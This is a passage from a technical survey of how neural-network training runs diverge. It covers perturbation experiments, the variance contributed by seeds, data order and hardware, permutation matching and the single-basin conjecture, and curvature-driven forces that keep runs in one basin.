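Liu and colleagues compared these nudges with a change of batch order. After 200 steps on different batches, the two copies' updates differed by about 1.43 times the length of one update, no matter when in training the copies separated. Perpendicular updates of equal length would differ by 1.41 times their length, so these updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions. For nudges, the difference ranged from 0.96 at step 2,000 to 0.04 at step 4,000. So in language models too, different batches keep the copies apart at every stage, while the effect of a single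 nudge depends on when it comes.

The perturbation can also come from the data. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights and replaced one of the 256 pieces of text in a single batch at step 200 of 9,536. Until then, each model was bit-for-bit identical to a twin trained without the new text. The replacement changed that step's gradient by a little over 2% of its size. Fifty steps later, the model predicted the inserted passage slightly better than models that had not been trained on it, but this advantage was no longer detectable by the end of training.

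By the end of training, the twins' weights were 44% as far apart as those of models trained from different seeds, but the barrier between the twins was only 3% as high. Speck and Shepard conclude that the swap moved the model within its basin. They made the swap 2% of the way through training, whereas image classifiers are most sensitive at the very start, so the result does not rule out an early unstable period in language models.

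### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a pretrained network on a new task, usually with less data. All fine-tuned copies of the network start from the same weights, which already contain a good deal of structure. If the copies end in different basins separated by a barrier, merging them by averaging their weights generally fails.

In 2020, *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* reported that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end in the same basin of the loss landscape and make similar mistakes, while those trained from random weights do neither.

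In language tasks, by contrast, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model can fall into a small number of separate basins. The tasks included recognising paraphrases and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A classifier's basin could indicate how it would handle text unlike its training data.

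Both studies relied on SGD noise, so they could only report whether a model was stable to noise of that size. Kwok and colleagues could increase the size of their nudges until even a stable model became unstable, which let them compare how stable different models are.

They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, then did the same in reverse. Fully pretrained networks were far more stable than networks trained from random weights. With nudges of up to 1% of the initial scale, the barriers never exceeded 0.01. Networks that had completed only 0.24% of their pretraining behaved more like untrained ones. Fine-tuning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse.

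The copies still moved far apart within their shared basin. In fine-tuning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a nudge of 0.001% at the start led to a final distance of 39.4 between the weights, and a nudge a thousand times larger increased it only slightly, to 40.4. Almost all of the distance came from training rather than from the nudge itself.

More pretraining did not always lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of BERT language models, on five language tasks, starting from its checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the tasks, QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), fine-tuning from the 2-million-step checkpoint gave the largest barriers.

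Later checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, could also be less stable than earlier ones when fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The effect appeared in a vision model too. A vision transformer that had received an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without it.

These results make the contrast between images and text less clear. Fine-tuned image models can lose stability too, and earlier and larger nudges led to higher barriers in all of these experiments. One difference was that in most vision experiments, copies that ended further apart in weight space also had higher barriers between them, while in fine-tuned BERT models distance barely predicted the barrier's height.

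Kwok and colleagues suggest that heavily pretrained models overfit their pretraining data and become brittle. They note that before fine-tuning, the 2-million-step MultiBERT had lower accuracy on QNLI and RTE than the earlier checkpoints. This is weak evidence, because all three checkpoints were essentially guessing at that point. They scored between 44% and 54% on these two-way choices, with losses of 0.70 to 0.75, and a model that always gives each answer a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. After fine-tuning, the 2-million-step checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks, with 91% on QNLI and 66% on RTE. The loss of stability, which Kwok and colleagues measured on averages of two runs per setting, still lacks a tested explanation.

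## Changing one source of randomness at a time: starting weights, data order and hardware

Starting weights, data order and rounding errors can each make two runs differ at first, but training may not enlarge these differences to the same final size, even if changing a single weight can redirect a whole run. In their ensemble paper, Fort and colleagues found that starting weights had a larger effect than data order, though data order added more at higher learning rates, where the noise in each batch moves the weights further. When they trained networks with the same starting weights and the same batches, the runs always learned exactly the same function on a TPU, but their predictions still differed on a GPU.

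Later studies disagree about how much more the starting weights matter, and some find no difference at all. To compare them, it helps to split the variation between runs into two parts. Let y be some result of training, such as whether a run labels a particular image correctly, and let w₀ be the starting weights. Then

Var(y) = E[Var(y | w₀)] + Var(E[y | w₀])

The first term is the average variation among runs that share their starting weights. The second is how much the average result varies from one set of starting weights to another, so it measures the effect the starting weights still have at the end of training. If runs with the same starting weights and different data orders vary as much as independent runs, the second term is zero and the starting weights have no remaining effect on the average result. The same formula applies to data order.

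### One source can give nearly all the variation

Summers and Dinneen trained 14-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, giving each source of randomness its own seed. For each source, they trained 100 networks, changing only that source's seed. They ran the GPU library in its slower deterministic mode to prevent rounding differences between runs, except when the library was the source being tested.

| What differs between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement | Accuracy gain from averaging two networks (points) |
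|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Rounding in the GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

If the four sources contributed equally and independently, each alone would produce a quarter of the variance, and so half of the standard deviation, or about 0.13. The measured value for each source is instead close to the full 0.26. Their effects do not add because any one source is enough to trigger the full divergence.

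The pattern held for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where networks whose starting weights differed by one bit disagreed on 20.6% of images and fully independent networks disagreed on 20.7%. It also held for a small recurrent language model. Pairs of these models disagreed on 17.3% of next-word predictions when only the starting weights differed, 17.3% when only the random operations inside the network differed, and 17.4% when both did.

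In simpler settings, the sources of randomness were not interchangeable. A linear classifier has a convex loss, so training moves toward the same minimum from any starting point. Runs that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 0.5% of images, while runs that differed in everything disagreed on 5.5%. Data order and augmentation matter far more for this classifier, probably because they keep perturbing the weights until the end of training. For a network with one convolutional hidden layer, changing one bit produced about half the disagreement of independent runs (6.4% against 12.7%), and the same was true of a small network on MNIST (0.30% against 0.56%). Sources of randomness become interchangeable only when training is unstable enough to amplify the smallest of them.

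Keller Jordan repeated the test with far more runs in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*), training a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 4,000 times per condition. A standard deviation estimated from 4,000 runs is uncertain by about 1% of its value, compared with about 7% for 100 runs, so Jordan could detect much smaller differences between sources of randomness than Summers and Dinneen could.

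In short training runs, varying one source of randomness changed accuracy less than varying all three, but from 32 epochs on, any one source gave about as much variation as all three together. After one epoch, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.33 points when all three seeds varied, and any single source produced 25% to 40% less variance. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.45 points with all three seeds and 0.38 with starting weights alone. After 64 epochs, it was 0.160 with all three and 0.158 with starting weights alone, a difference that is not statistically significant.

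Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and compared the trained network with one trained identically without that change. With short training, such pairs disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of test images, versus about 8.5% for pairs with different seeds. With 128 epochs of training, the rates were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively. Changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

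### What the spread in accuracy measures

Several of these comparisons use the standard deviation of accuracy, which may seem a poor guide to whether networks differ. Jordan found a reason why it works better than expected. Over 60,000 runs of 64 epochs, a network's error on one test image told almost nothing about its errors on others. If a run gets image i wrong with probability ε_i, and errors on different images are independent, then the variance of accuracy on n test images is

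(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

If a run misclassifies image i with probability ε_i, two runs split on that image, one right and one wrong, with probability 2ε_i(1 − ε_i). The variance of accuracy over n images is therefore d/(2n), where d is the share of images on which two runs split. The measured standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points on 10,000 images gives a d of about 4.4%. That fits the disagreement of about 5% in the longer runs, which also includes images that both networks give different wrong labels. So for fully trained networks, the spread in accuracy roughly measures how many images one run gets right and another gets wrong.

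A higher test score from a lucky seed is weak evidence of a better run, because most of the advantage is specific to that test set. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images from the same source would vary by only 0.033 percentage points between runs. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

### Experiments in which starting weights leave a trace

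Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found a clear difference between the sources of randomness. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times per condition, on CPUs and on GPUs. To fix the data order, they stored every batch in advance, including the augmented images, so data order and augmentation count as one source.

| What differs between runs | Disagreement on CPU | Disagreement on GPU |
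|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 7.87% | 7.73% |
| Data order and augmentation only | 5.74% | 5.85% |
| No seed differs | 0% | 3.7% |

On a CPU, independent runs disagreed on 7.96% of images. Runs that shared their data order disagreed about as often, so sharing the order had no measurable effect. Runs that shared their starting weights disagreed on over a quarter fewer images. Accuracy was within 0.2 points across all conditions, so differences in error rate cannot explain the gap. These results support the earlier finding of Fort and colleagues but conflict with that of Summers and Dinneen, whose networks differed by the same amount whichever seed they shared.

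The conflict matters for the earliest children in the parent-and-child experiments, which share only their starting weights. These children would be noticeably more alike than independent networks according to Bhojanapalli and colleagues' measurements, but no more alike according to Summers and Dinneen's.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used 200 seeds per source of randomness on a wider range of tasks, which included image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. The text reports that starting weights caused about as much variance in test performance as data order, although Jordan cites the paper as evidence that data order matters more.

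Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data caused the most variance. They repeatedly drew a new training set at random from the available examples and tested on the examples left out. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other sources because each redraw also changes the test examples, and they found that the limited size of the test set explained most of the variance in their classification tasks. Their segmentation and BERT networks also started from pretrained weights. In such networks, the seed for starting weights normally affects only the few layers added for the new task, so a small effect there doesn't show that starting weights matter little when training from scratch.

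### Hardware with every seed fixed

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained networks on GPUs with all seeds fixed, and the runs still disagreed on 3.7% of images. The weights of such runs separated within 100 steps, while CPU runs still had identical weights after 10,000 steps, so rounding differences were the only cause. These differences produced nearly half as much disagreement as changing every source of randomness.

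Summers and Dinneen found that rounding produced 10.5% disagreement, compared with 10.7% for all sources, so it had almost as much effect as drawing new starting weights. Both results show that tiny errors can have substantial effects, but the effects differ in size by a factor of two. The ResNet-32 runs seem to have kept some similarity from their shared seeds.

Because of hardware noise, a GPU experiment meant to vary only the data order also varies the rounding. This made little difference in the table above, where the figure was 5.85% on the GPU and 5.74% on the CPU. Adding a small source of randomness to a larger one changes almost nothing, because the larger one has already separated the runs. Hardware noise is a more serious problem when a researcher wants two runs to be identical up to a certain step. Without deterministic operations, they will have drifted apart before that step.

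### Randomness that starts late

Summers and Dinneen also tested when each source has its effect by training networks identically for a number of epochs and only then letting one seed vary. The standard deviation of accuracy was almost as high when the randomness began after 50 epochs as when it was present from the start, and it fell only gradually with later starts. If instability in the first few epochs were responsible for the variation, a late start should have nearly removed it.

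Fifty epochs are about 4,900 steps in Summers and Dinneen's setting. The ResNet-20 of Frankle and colleagues was stable to SGD noise from step 2,000, though with a different batch size and learning rate, so many of the networks that separated late may well have shared a basin. The result fits Frankle and colleagues' count of differently labelled images better than it fits the finding of Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues that predictions become more alike when copies separate later. Part of the conflict may come from the measure, because Summers and Dinneen plotted the spread in accuracy, which reflects images that change from right to wrong but not those that change from one wrong label to another.

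### Seeds in language-model pretraining

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how best to train language models when text is scarce and computing power is not. One of their methods is ensembling, so they needed to know which randomness makes the models differ. They trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, five models for each condition:

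| What differs between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Each source alone gives about 90% of the full spread, similar to the result for image classifiers. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by roughly a third of its value, so the figures are compatible with the sources being interchangeable but do not establish it. If the two sources contributed independently, with standard deviations of 0.0076 and 0.0072, the combined standard deviation would be 0.0105, which five runs cannot reliably distinguish from the observed 0.0082.

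The ensembles are better evidence. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of averaging, with data order slightly ahead. Fort and colleagues found the reverse order in image classifiers, but the gap is small. The training recipe was also unusual for a language model, with 16 passes over the text and a weight decay of 1.6, compared with the common value of 0.1. These settings, tuned for this model size, make the training more like that of an image classifier than like ordinary pretraining, which often uses each text about once.

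### The scale of the starting weights

The person training a network chooses the scale of its starting weights, which is the width of the distribution they are drawn from. The seed then determines the particular weights drawn. All the experiments above keep the scale fixed and change the draw.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, did the opposite. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales between 0.1 and 2.5, using ten seeds for each scale and averaging the accuracy over the seeds. Their measure of memory is the gap between the best and the worst of these averages:

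memory = max over σ of mean accuracy(σ) − min over σ of mean accuracy(σ)

For a ResNet-9 trained with plain SGD, a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from about 85% at the smallest scale to under 59% at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points. Every one of these networks still fitted more than 99.5% of its training images. With the same learning rate and number of epochs, the gap was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for its variant AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, a newer optimiser. The gap was zero for a well-tuned SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation, which reached 94.2% accuracy.

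The networks use batch normalisation, which is a likely reason scale matters so much at a low learning rate. Multiplying a normalised layer's weights by c leaves its output unchanged but divides the gradient by c. Each step is then c times smaller while the weights are c times larger, so the relative change per step is c² times smaller. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 2.5 is a factor of 25, which makes each relative step 625 times smaller at the start. A large scale therefore acts much like a very low learning rate.

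Das and colleagues propose that forgetting follows a clock other than the number of epochs. For SGD it is

T = (1/b) Σ η_k²

where b is the batch size, η_k is the learning rate at step k, and the sum runs over all steps. For a fixed number of epochs, the number of steps is inversely proportional to b, so T grows with the square of the learning rate and falls with the square of the batch size. If all runs follow the same kind of schedule, their SGD results line up with the clock as follows:

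| SGD recipe | T relative to the first row | Gap between scales (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001, batch 128, 300 epochs | 1 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | 17 | almost unchanged |
| Learning rate 0.001, batch 16 | 64 | 22.8 |
| Learning rate 0.01, batch 128 | 100 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.01, batch 16 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| Learning rate 0.1, batch 128 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.1, batch 16 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

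The gap shrinks as T increases, with one small reversal, and recipes with similar values of T have similar gaps. This also explains why training 17 times longer had so little effect, since a tenfold increase in the learning rate multiplies T by 100.

With weight decay of strength λ, step k multiplies the weights by 1 − η_kλ, where η_k is the learning rate at that step. Over a whole run, the contribution of the starting weights therefore shrinks to about e^(−λ Σ η_k) of its original size. With a learning rate of 0.01 that falls gradually to zero, a λ of 0.01 and batches of 128, the exponent after 300 epochs is between −5 and −6, which leaves less than 1%. The measured gap for this recipe was 0.3 points.

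A training recipe can give the same average accuracy at every scale while each individual network still depends on every random number used in its training. The well-tuned recipe of Das and colleagues closely resembles Jordan's, with the same network depth, momentum and weight decay, and about the same accuracy. Jordan's networks still disagreed on about 5% of test images from seed to seed, and averages over ten seeds hide this kind of difference.

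### Why the experiments may disagree

In all the experiments that trained nonlinear networks from scratch, changing one source of randomness was enough to produce a large part of the variation seen when every source changed, and the contributions of separate sources were not additive. The results differ on whether networks with the same starting weights end up more alike than networks that share no source of randomness.

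Training length is the best-supported explanation, because Jordan varied it within one experiment. In short runs, networks kept some of what they shared, but this had disappeared by 32 epochs. Fort and colleagues trained their two smaller networks for at most 40 epochs, without augmentation, using Adam at a low learning rate. Some remaining influence of the starting weights is unsurprising under those conditions.

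The learning rate probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. Fort and colleagues found that data order contributed more at higher rates, and Ly and Gong found that runs from nearly identical starting weights ended up alike at low rates. But when Summers and Dinneen lowered their peak learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1, changing the data order still produced about as much disagreement (11.6%) as changing the starting weights (11.7%). They trained for 500 epochs with substantial weight decay, so the runs may have been long enough to erase the effect of the starting weights even at the lower rate.

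Weight decay might explain the ResNet-32 result of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, whose main experiments, on other networks, used a fifth of the weight decay that Summers and Dinneen used. This is a guess by analogy with the scale of the starting weights. But training could erase the scale quickly and still keep some trace of the random draw, such as which neurons began closest to detecting a useful pattern. A direct test would vary weight decay and training length together, and compare pairs of networks that share only their starting weights with pairs that share nothing.

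## What separates the solutions: reordered neurons and rising curvature

Two runs usually finish with a loss barrier between them, whichever source of randomness made them differ. They may still have found the same solution, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Two runs could in principle learn the same function with their neurons arranged differently.

### The same network in another order

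Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With incoming weights of 1 and −1, the first neuron outputs x for positive inputs and the second outputs −x for negative ones, so the network computes |x|. A second network with incoming weights −1 and 1 has the same neurons in the opposite order, so it also computes |x|.

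On the straight line between the two networks, the incoming weights are 1 − 2λ and −(1 − 2λ), and the output is |1 − 2λ|·|x|. At the midpoint both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the task is to compute |x|, the loss is zero at both ends of the line and high in the middle, even though the networks at the two ends compute the same function.

The same trick works in any layer. If the layer has weights W and biases b, and the next layer has weights V, then for any permutation matrix P the weights

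W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, V′ = VPᵀ

give the same function, because the next layer reads its inputs in the new order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orders for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ for a VGG-16. Every trained network has that many exact copies elsewhere in weight space.

Reordering alone does not explain the differences between runs. Reordered copies of a network give the same answer to every input, while the independently trained ResNets of Summers and Dinneen disagreed on 10.7% of test images. But reordering could still explain the barrier, because two runs may find different functions that would lie in one basin if their neurons were put in matching order.

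### The single-basin conjecture

In 2021, Entezari, Sedghi, Saukh and Neyshabur conjectured that most solutions SGD finds for sufficiently wide networks belong to a set whose members can have their neurons reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two. The conjecture allows for rare exceptions.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of the claim that reordering neurons removes the barriers between solutions. In the weakest, the order a network needs may depend on which network it is paired with. If we reorder networks B and C so that each connects to A without a barrier, there may still be a barrier between B and C, and reordering them to remove it may bring back a barrier with A. For all solutions to share one basin, each network needs a single order that connects it to all the others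 without barriers.

Matching many networks is also harder in practice. Ainsworth and colleagues' method for more than two networks repeatedly reorders one network's neurons to bring it closer to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may not lie in any basin, since averaging unmatched networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. It proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one.

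Proofs that solutions connect once their neurons are reordered cover only simple cases. Entezari and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with random starting weights, as *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) recounts. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) treats linear networks, which only multiply weight matrices together. If these matrices are invertible, no continuous path of solutions can change the sign of a determinant, because the determinant would have to pass through zero. Swapping two neurons flips the sign, so every solution connects to every other once reordering is allowed. These paths may be curved, so the result does not prove that straight lines connect the solutions.

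### How matching works

Nobody can try 10³⁴⁹⁸ orders, so testing the conjecture takes a search method. Ainsworth and colleagues offer three.

*Activation matching* runs both networks on the training data and records how strongly each neuron responds to each example. It then pairs the neurons of one network with those of the other to make the total squared difference between their responses as small as possible. Each layer is a separate pairing problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

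*Weight matching* needs no data. It reorders one network's neurons to bring the two networks' weights as close together as possible, which is equivalent to maximizing the dot product of their weight vectors. In the |x| example, the incoming and outgoing weights are (1, −1, 1, 1) for one network and (−1, 1, 1, 1) for the other. Swapping the second network's neurons raises the dot product from 0 to 4, so the method makes the swap, and the two networks then have identical weights.

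In a deeper network, the best order for one layer's neurons depends on the order of the neurons in neighboring layers, because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best joint order is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so they approximate it. They find the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then move to another layer, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

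The third method learns the order of the neurons through training. It adjusts a set of weights to lower the loss at the midpoint between the networks, and at each step replaces those weights with the nearest true reordering. This method gave the flattest lines, but only by a modest margin, and it required much more computation.

### Results by width and architecture

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, and networks between the two endpoints had lower test loss than either. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks with different numbers of neurons per layer. At the standard width, a barrier remained after weight matching. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider and disappeared for wide ResNets, which was the first time anyone had connected independently trained ResNets without a barrier. On ImageNet, matching lowered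 the barrier by 67%.

Much of the evidence on diverging runs comes from a ResNet-20 at or near its standard width, where matching neurons by reordering them fails. The method's success with wide networks therefore doesn't show that the basins in the ResNet-20 experiments are one basin.

Ainsworth and colleagues give two possible reasons for the failure in narrow networks. Their search may miss the right order, or narrow networks may differ in some way that no reordering can undo, such as when one network computes a feature in an earlier layer than the other. A failed search cannot show that no suitable order exists, and they call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

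They show that whether the conjecture holds depends on how the networks were trained. They construct solutions that no reordering can connect, although SGD would not normally find them. They also failed to connect small networks early in training, and the barrier after matching fell only gradually as training went on. Training therefore brings solutions into one basin up to reordering, which the architecture alone does not guarantee.

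### Transformers

In attention, the core operation of transformers, reordering is only one of the weight changes that leave the output the same. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by two weight matrices, Q and K, to produce a *query* and a *key*. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. Multiplying Q by an invertible matrix and K by a matching inverse leaves every dot product unchanged. Two transformers can therefore compute the same function even if no reordering turns one into the other.

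*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this freedom depends on how a transformer encodes word order. The original sinusoidal encoding adds a position signal to the input and preserves all of this freedom. The rotary encoding, common in current language models, puts a rotation between query and key, so only matrices that commute with these rotations still cancel out. This leaves a much smaller set of equivalent networks.

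Their matching method first pairs the heads of the two networks, then looks for the best invertible matrices within each pair. They tested it on six-layer transformers whose first attention layer they had retrained from new random weights, with everything else frozen. Matching reduced the barrier to between 7% and 12% of its original height. Reordering the heads alone left between 41% and 96%, so permutations are only part of the correction for attention.

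These networks shared all their weights outside one layer, so they were far from independent. When Tran and colleagues retrained the whole network from new random weights, the barrier disappeared only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and on three large text collections, even after they tried many head orders and random seeds. They describe the failures as typical of large language models and say that transformers that read their whole input at once connect consistently. But the ImageNet network also reads its whole input at once, so dataset size seems to fit their results better.

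Here too, the search could be responsible for the failure. Nobody has a complete list of the changes that preserve a deep transformer's function, and there is no general way to certify that a match is the best one. As of 2026, results from wide image classifiers and from transformers trained on small datasets support the single-basin conjecture, but results from the larger transformers do not.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, add that the optimiser also matters. Loss rose substantially along the straight line between two GPT-2 models trained with the same optimiser, though curved low-loss paths connected them. Networks trained with AdamW had visibly different weights from those trained with Muon. The researchers also construct a small network for which the two optimisers reach perfect solutions, but loss rises along every path between them, even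 curved ones. Reordering neurons couldn't connect these solutions unless it moved one into the other's region.

### Evidence that the functions differ

The copies that Kwok and colleagues nudged apart are a good test of the reordering explanation because both begin with their neurons in the same order. If the nudge merely led some neurons to swap roles, weight matching should lower the barrier between the copies. It did not, although it usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks with different starting weights. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the nudge led to real differences in function, but they allow that a matching method that uses more computation might do better.

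Their comparison of internal signals supports the same conclusion. Angular CKA does not depend on the order of the neurons, so reordering cannot explain the larger distances they measured after earlier and larger nudges. Even copies with no barrier between them had a distance above zero.

A basin therefore contains more than one function. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis that reprints a 2022 paper by Yunis and co-authors, Yunis (2026) measures how much the networks in a basin have in common. The experiment extends the copying procedure of Frankle and colleagues from two copies to many, and the copies' final weights are the corners of a region in weight space.

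When the copies separated late enough, random mixtures of all the corners almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest corner, while random steps away from a corner almost always raised the loss. The region also had many dimensions. Yunis trained over 300 copies of a LeNet, and their weights showed no sign of fitting into a space with fewer dimensions than that many copies can span.

Yunis then collected the training examples that every corner of a basin classified correctly. For networks that didn't fit their training data perfectly, this set was substantially smaller than the set each network got right on its own. The set shared by several basins was smaller still. Accuracy also improved inside the region, so mixtures get right some examples that individual corners get wrong. Yunis infers that many examples can switch between right and wrong with little effect on the loss, and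 that reordering cannot explain much of the similarity between basins.

Part of the shrinkage is automatic, however. If ten networks each classify 90% of examples correctly and make independent errors, all ten are right on only 35% of examples. Adding networks from a second basin can shrink the set of examples that every network gets right, but cannot enlarge it. Without a baseline for this effect, the counts show that networks in one basin differ, but not how much more the basins differ from each other. Hepburn and colleagues provide better evidence for that comparison, finding that models from the same basin share mistakes more often than models from different basins.

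A later chapter of the thesis examines what networks in the same basin have in common. Any weight matrix can be split into pairs of directions, called singular vectors, each pair with a strength. The strongest directions settle early in training. Copies that separated late enough to have no barrier between them shared a small number of these directions, while networks without a shared start shared neither the directions nor a basin. This is a correlation, and it is hard to interpret because swapping neurons also rearranges the entries of the singular vectors. Two runs from different seeds could have the same directions with their entries in a different order and appear unrelated.

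### What a flat line after matching leaves unchanged

Reordering a network's neurons does not change its predictions, so two networks that disagree on 10% of the test images before matching still disagree on the same images afterwards, even if matching removes the loss barrier between them.

Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 in two and trained a ResNet-20 on each part, so the two networks surely learned different functions. One network saw 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and the second saw the rest. After weight matching, a network with their averaged weights had a lower test loss across all the classes than either original, although not a higher accuracy. Averaging the two networks' predictions worked better still. If the matched networks had computed the same function, there would have been nothing for either kind of averaging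 to combine.

Conversely, networks far apart in weight space can give identical outputs, and not only because their neurons are reordered. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found another reason, which depends on the data. In small networks trained on MNIST, some neurons are switched off for many images, so certain combinations of their incoming weights can change without affecting any output on the dataset. For this reason, between 16% and 64% of all directions in weight space in the second and third layers had almost no effect, up to a limited distance. In one network, the weights could move about 300 times further along these directions than along random ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

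### Why a run stays in its basin

Draxler and colleagues found that curved paths of low loss connect the solutions of independent runs, so the loss alone should not stop a run from moving along one. In practice, runs rarely do. In December 2025, Di Carlo and colleagues proposed that this is because the loss is nearly constant along the path, but the curvature across it increases away from the ends, and the noise in SGD pushes the weights towards the ends, where the curvature is lower.

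They illustrate the mechanism with two coordinates. Let y be the position along the path and x the position across it, with the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The floor, at x = 0, has zero loss everywhere, and g(y) is the curvature of the walls at y. Noise keeps knocking x away from the floor, and its average square settles at T/g(y). Here T is the strength of the noise, roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Whenever x is off the floor, the loss also slopes along y, by ½ g′(y) x². On average that slope is ½ T g′(y)/g(y), so the network moves along the path as if the floor had the height

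V_eff(y) = ½ T ln g(y)

The paper leaves out the ½, which doubles the force but does not change its direction. Di Carlo and colleagues call this force *entropic*, a term from physics for forces that come from random motion rather than a difference in energy. Without noise, T is zero and the force vanishes.

Over a long enough run, the network spends time at each y in proportion to 1/√g(y), so it spends half as much time where the walls are four times as curved. Real networks have many directions across the path, and their effects multiply. If 20 of them become four times as curved, the time falls by a factor of about a million. The noise strength T cancels out of this ratio, so adding noise does not increase the relative time spent where the walls are steeper, although it does help the network climb over barriers in the loss.

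### The experiments on curvature

Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, which have more neurons per layer, on CIFAR-10 from several seeds and connected pairs of the trained networks using the path-finding method of Draxler and colleagues. They measured the curvature of the loss along each path in three ways, including the largest curvature in any direction and the sum of the curvatures over all directions. The curvature rose sharply away from the endpoints in every direction they could estimate, although the loss there was often lower than at the endpoints.

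They then placed a network on the path and trained it further with SGD, moving it back to the nearest point of the path after every 15 steps. Moving it back after every step would have removed the sideways motion that produces the force. The force pushed the network towards the nearer endpoint even though the loss rose slightly on the way. The network drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected from the mechanism, and faster with Adam or momentum than with plain SGD.

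The simple model correctly predicts the direction of the drift but probably not its speed. If the force is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, the time to drift back should grow in proportion to the batch size, but in the experiments it grew roughly exponentially. Di Carlo and colleagues also note that SGD noise differs from the model's idealised noise.

The same rise in curvature appears on the straight lines between copies of one network that separated partway through training. For both a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the rise still appeared between copies that separated too late to have a loss barrier between them. Di Carlo and colleagues infer that loss barriers determine the region early in training and curvature narrows it down later. Their comparison is loose because it compares the ratio of highest to lowest loss along the line with the same ratio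 for curvature. A loss that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has doubled, but such ratios reveal little about how strongly either quantity acts on the weights.

### How far the explanation reaches

The network drifted back to the endpoints only while it was constrained to the path. Without that constraint, ordinary SGD left the path in other directions, so the experiment does not show that an unconstrained run would return to the solution it started from.

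The measured paths are a small and biased sample of the low-loss paths between two solutions, as Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge. They saw similar bumps in curvature on curved and straight paths, which eases this concern somewhat, but other paths may be flatter. The way the paths were made could also contribute to the bumps. The endpoints had 200 epochs of noisy training, which tends to find flat regions, while the points in between had about 25 epochs at most. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that lower loss cannot be the cause, because the curvature kept rising along stretches where the loss was constant. But longer training at a high learning rate might still flatten the middle of the path.

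A training run can cross a region of high curvature, but it is very unlikely to. If this account is right, averaging the weights of several networks can produce a network that ordinary training would hardly ever reach, even when the loss stays low all the way between them.

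## Ensembles built inside one basin, and what diversity is worth

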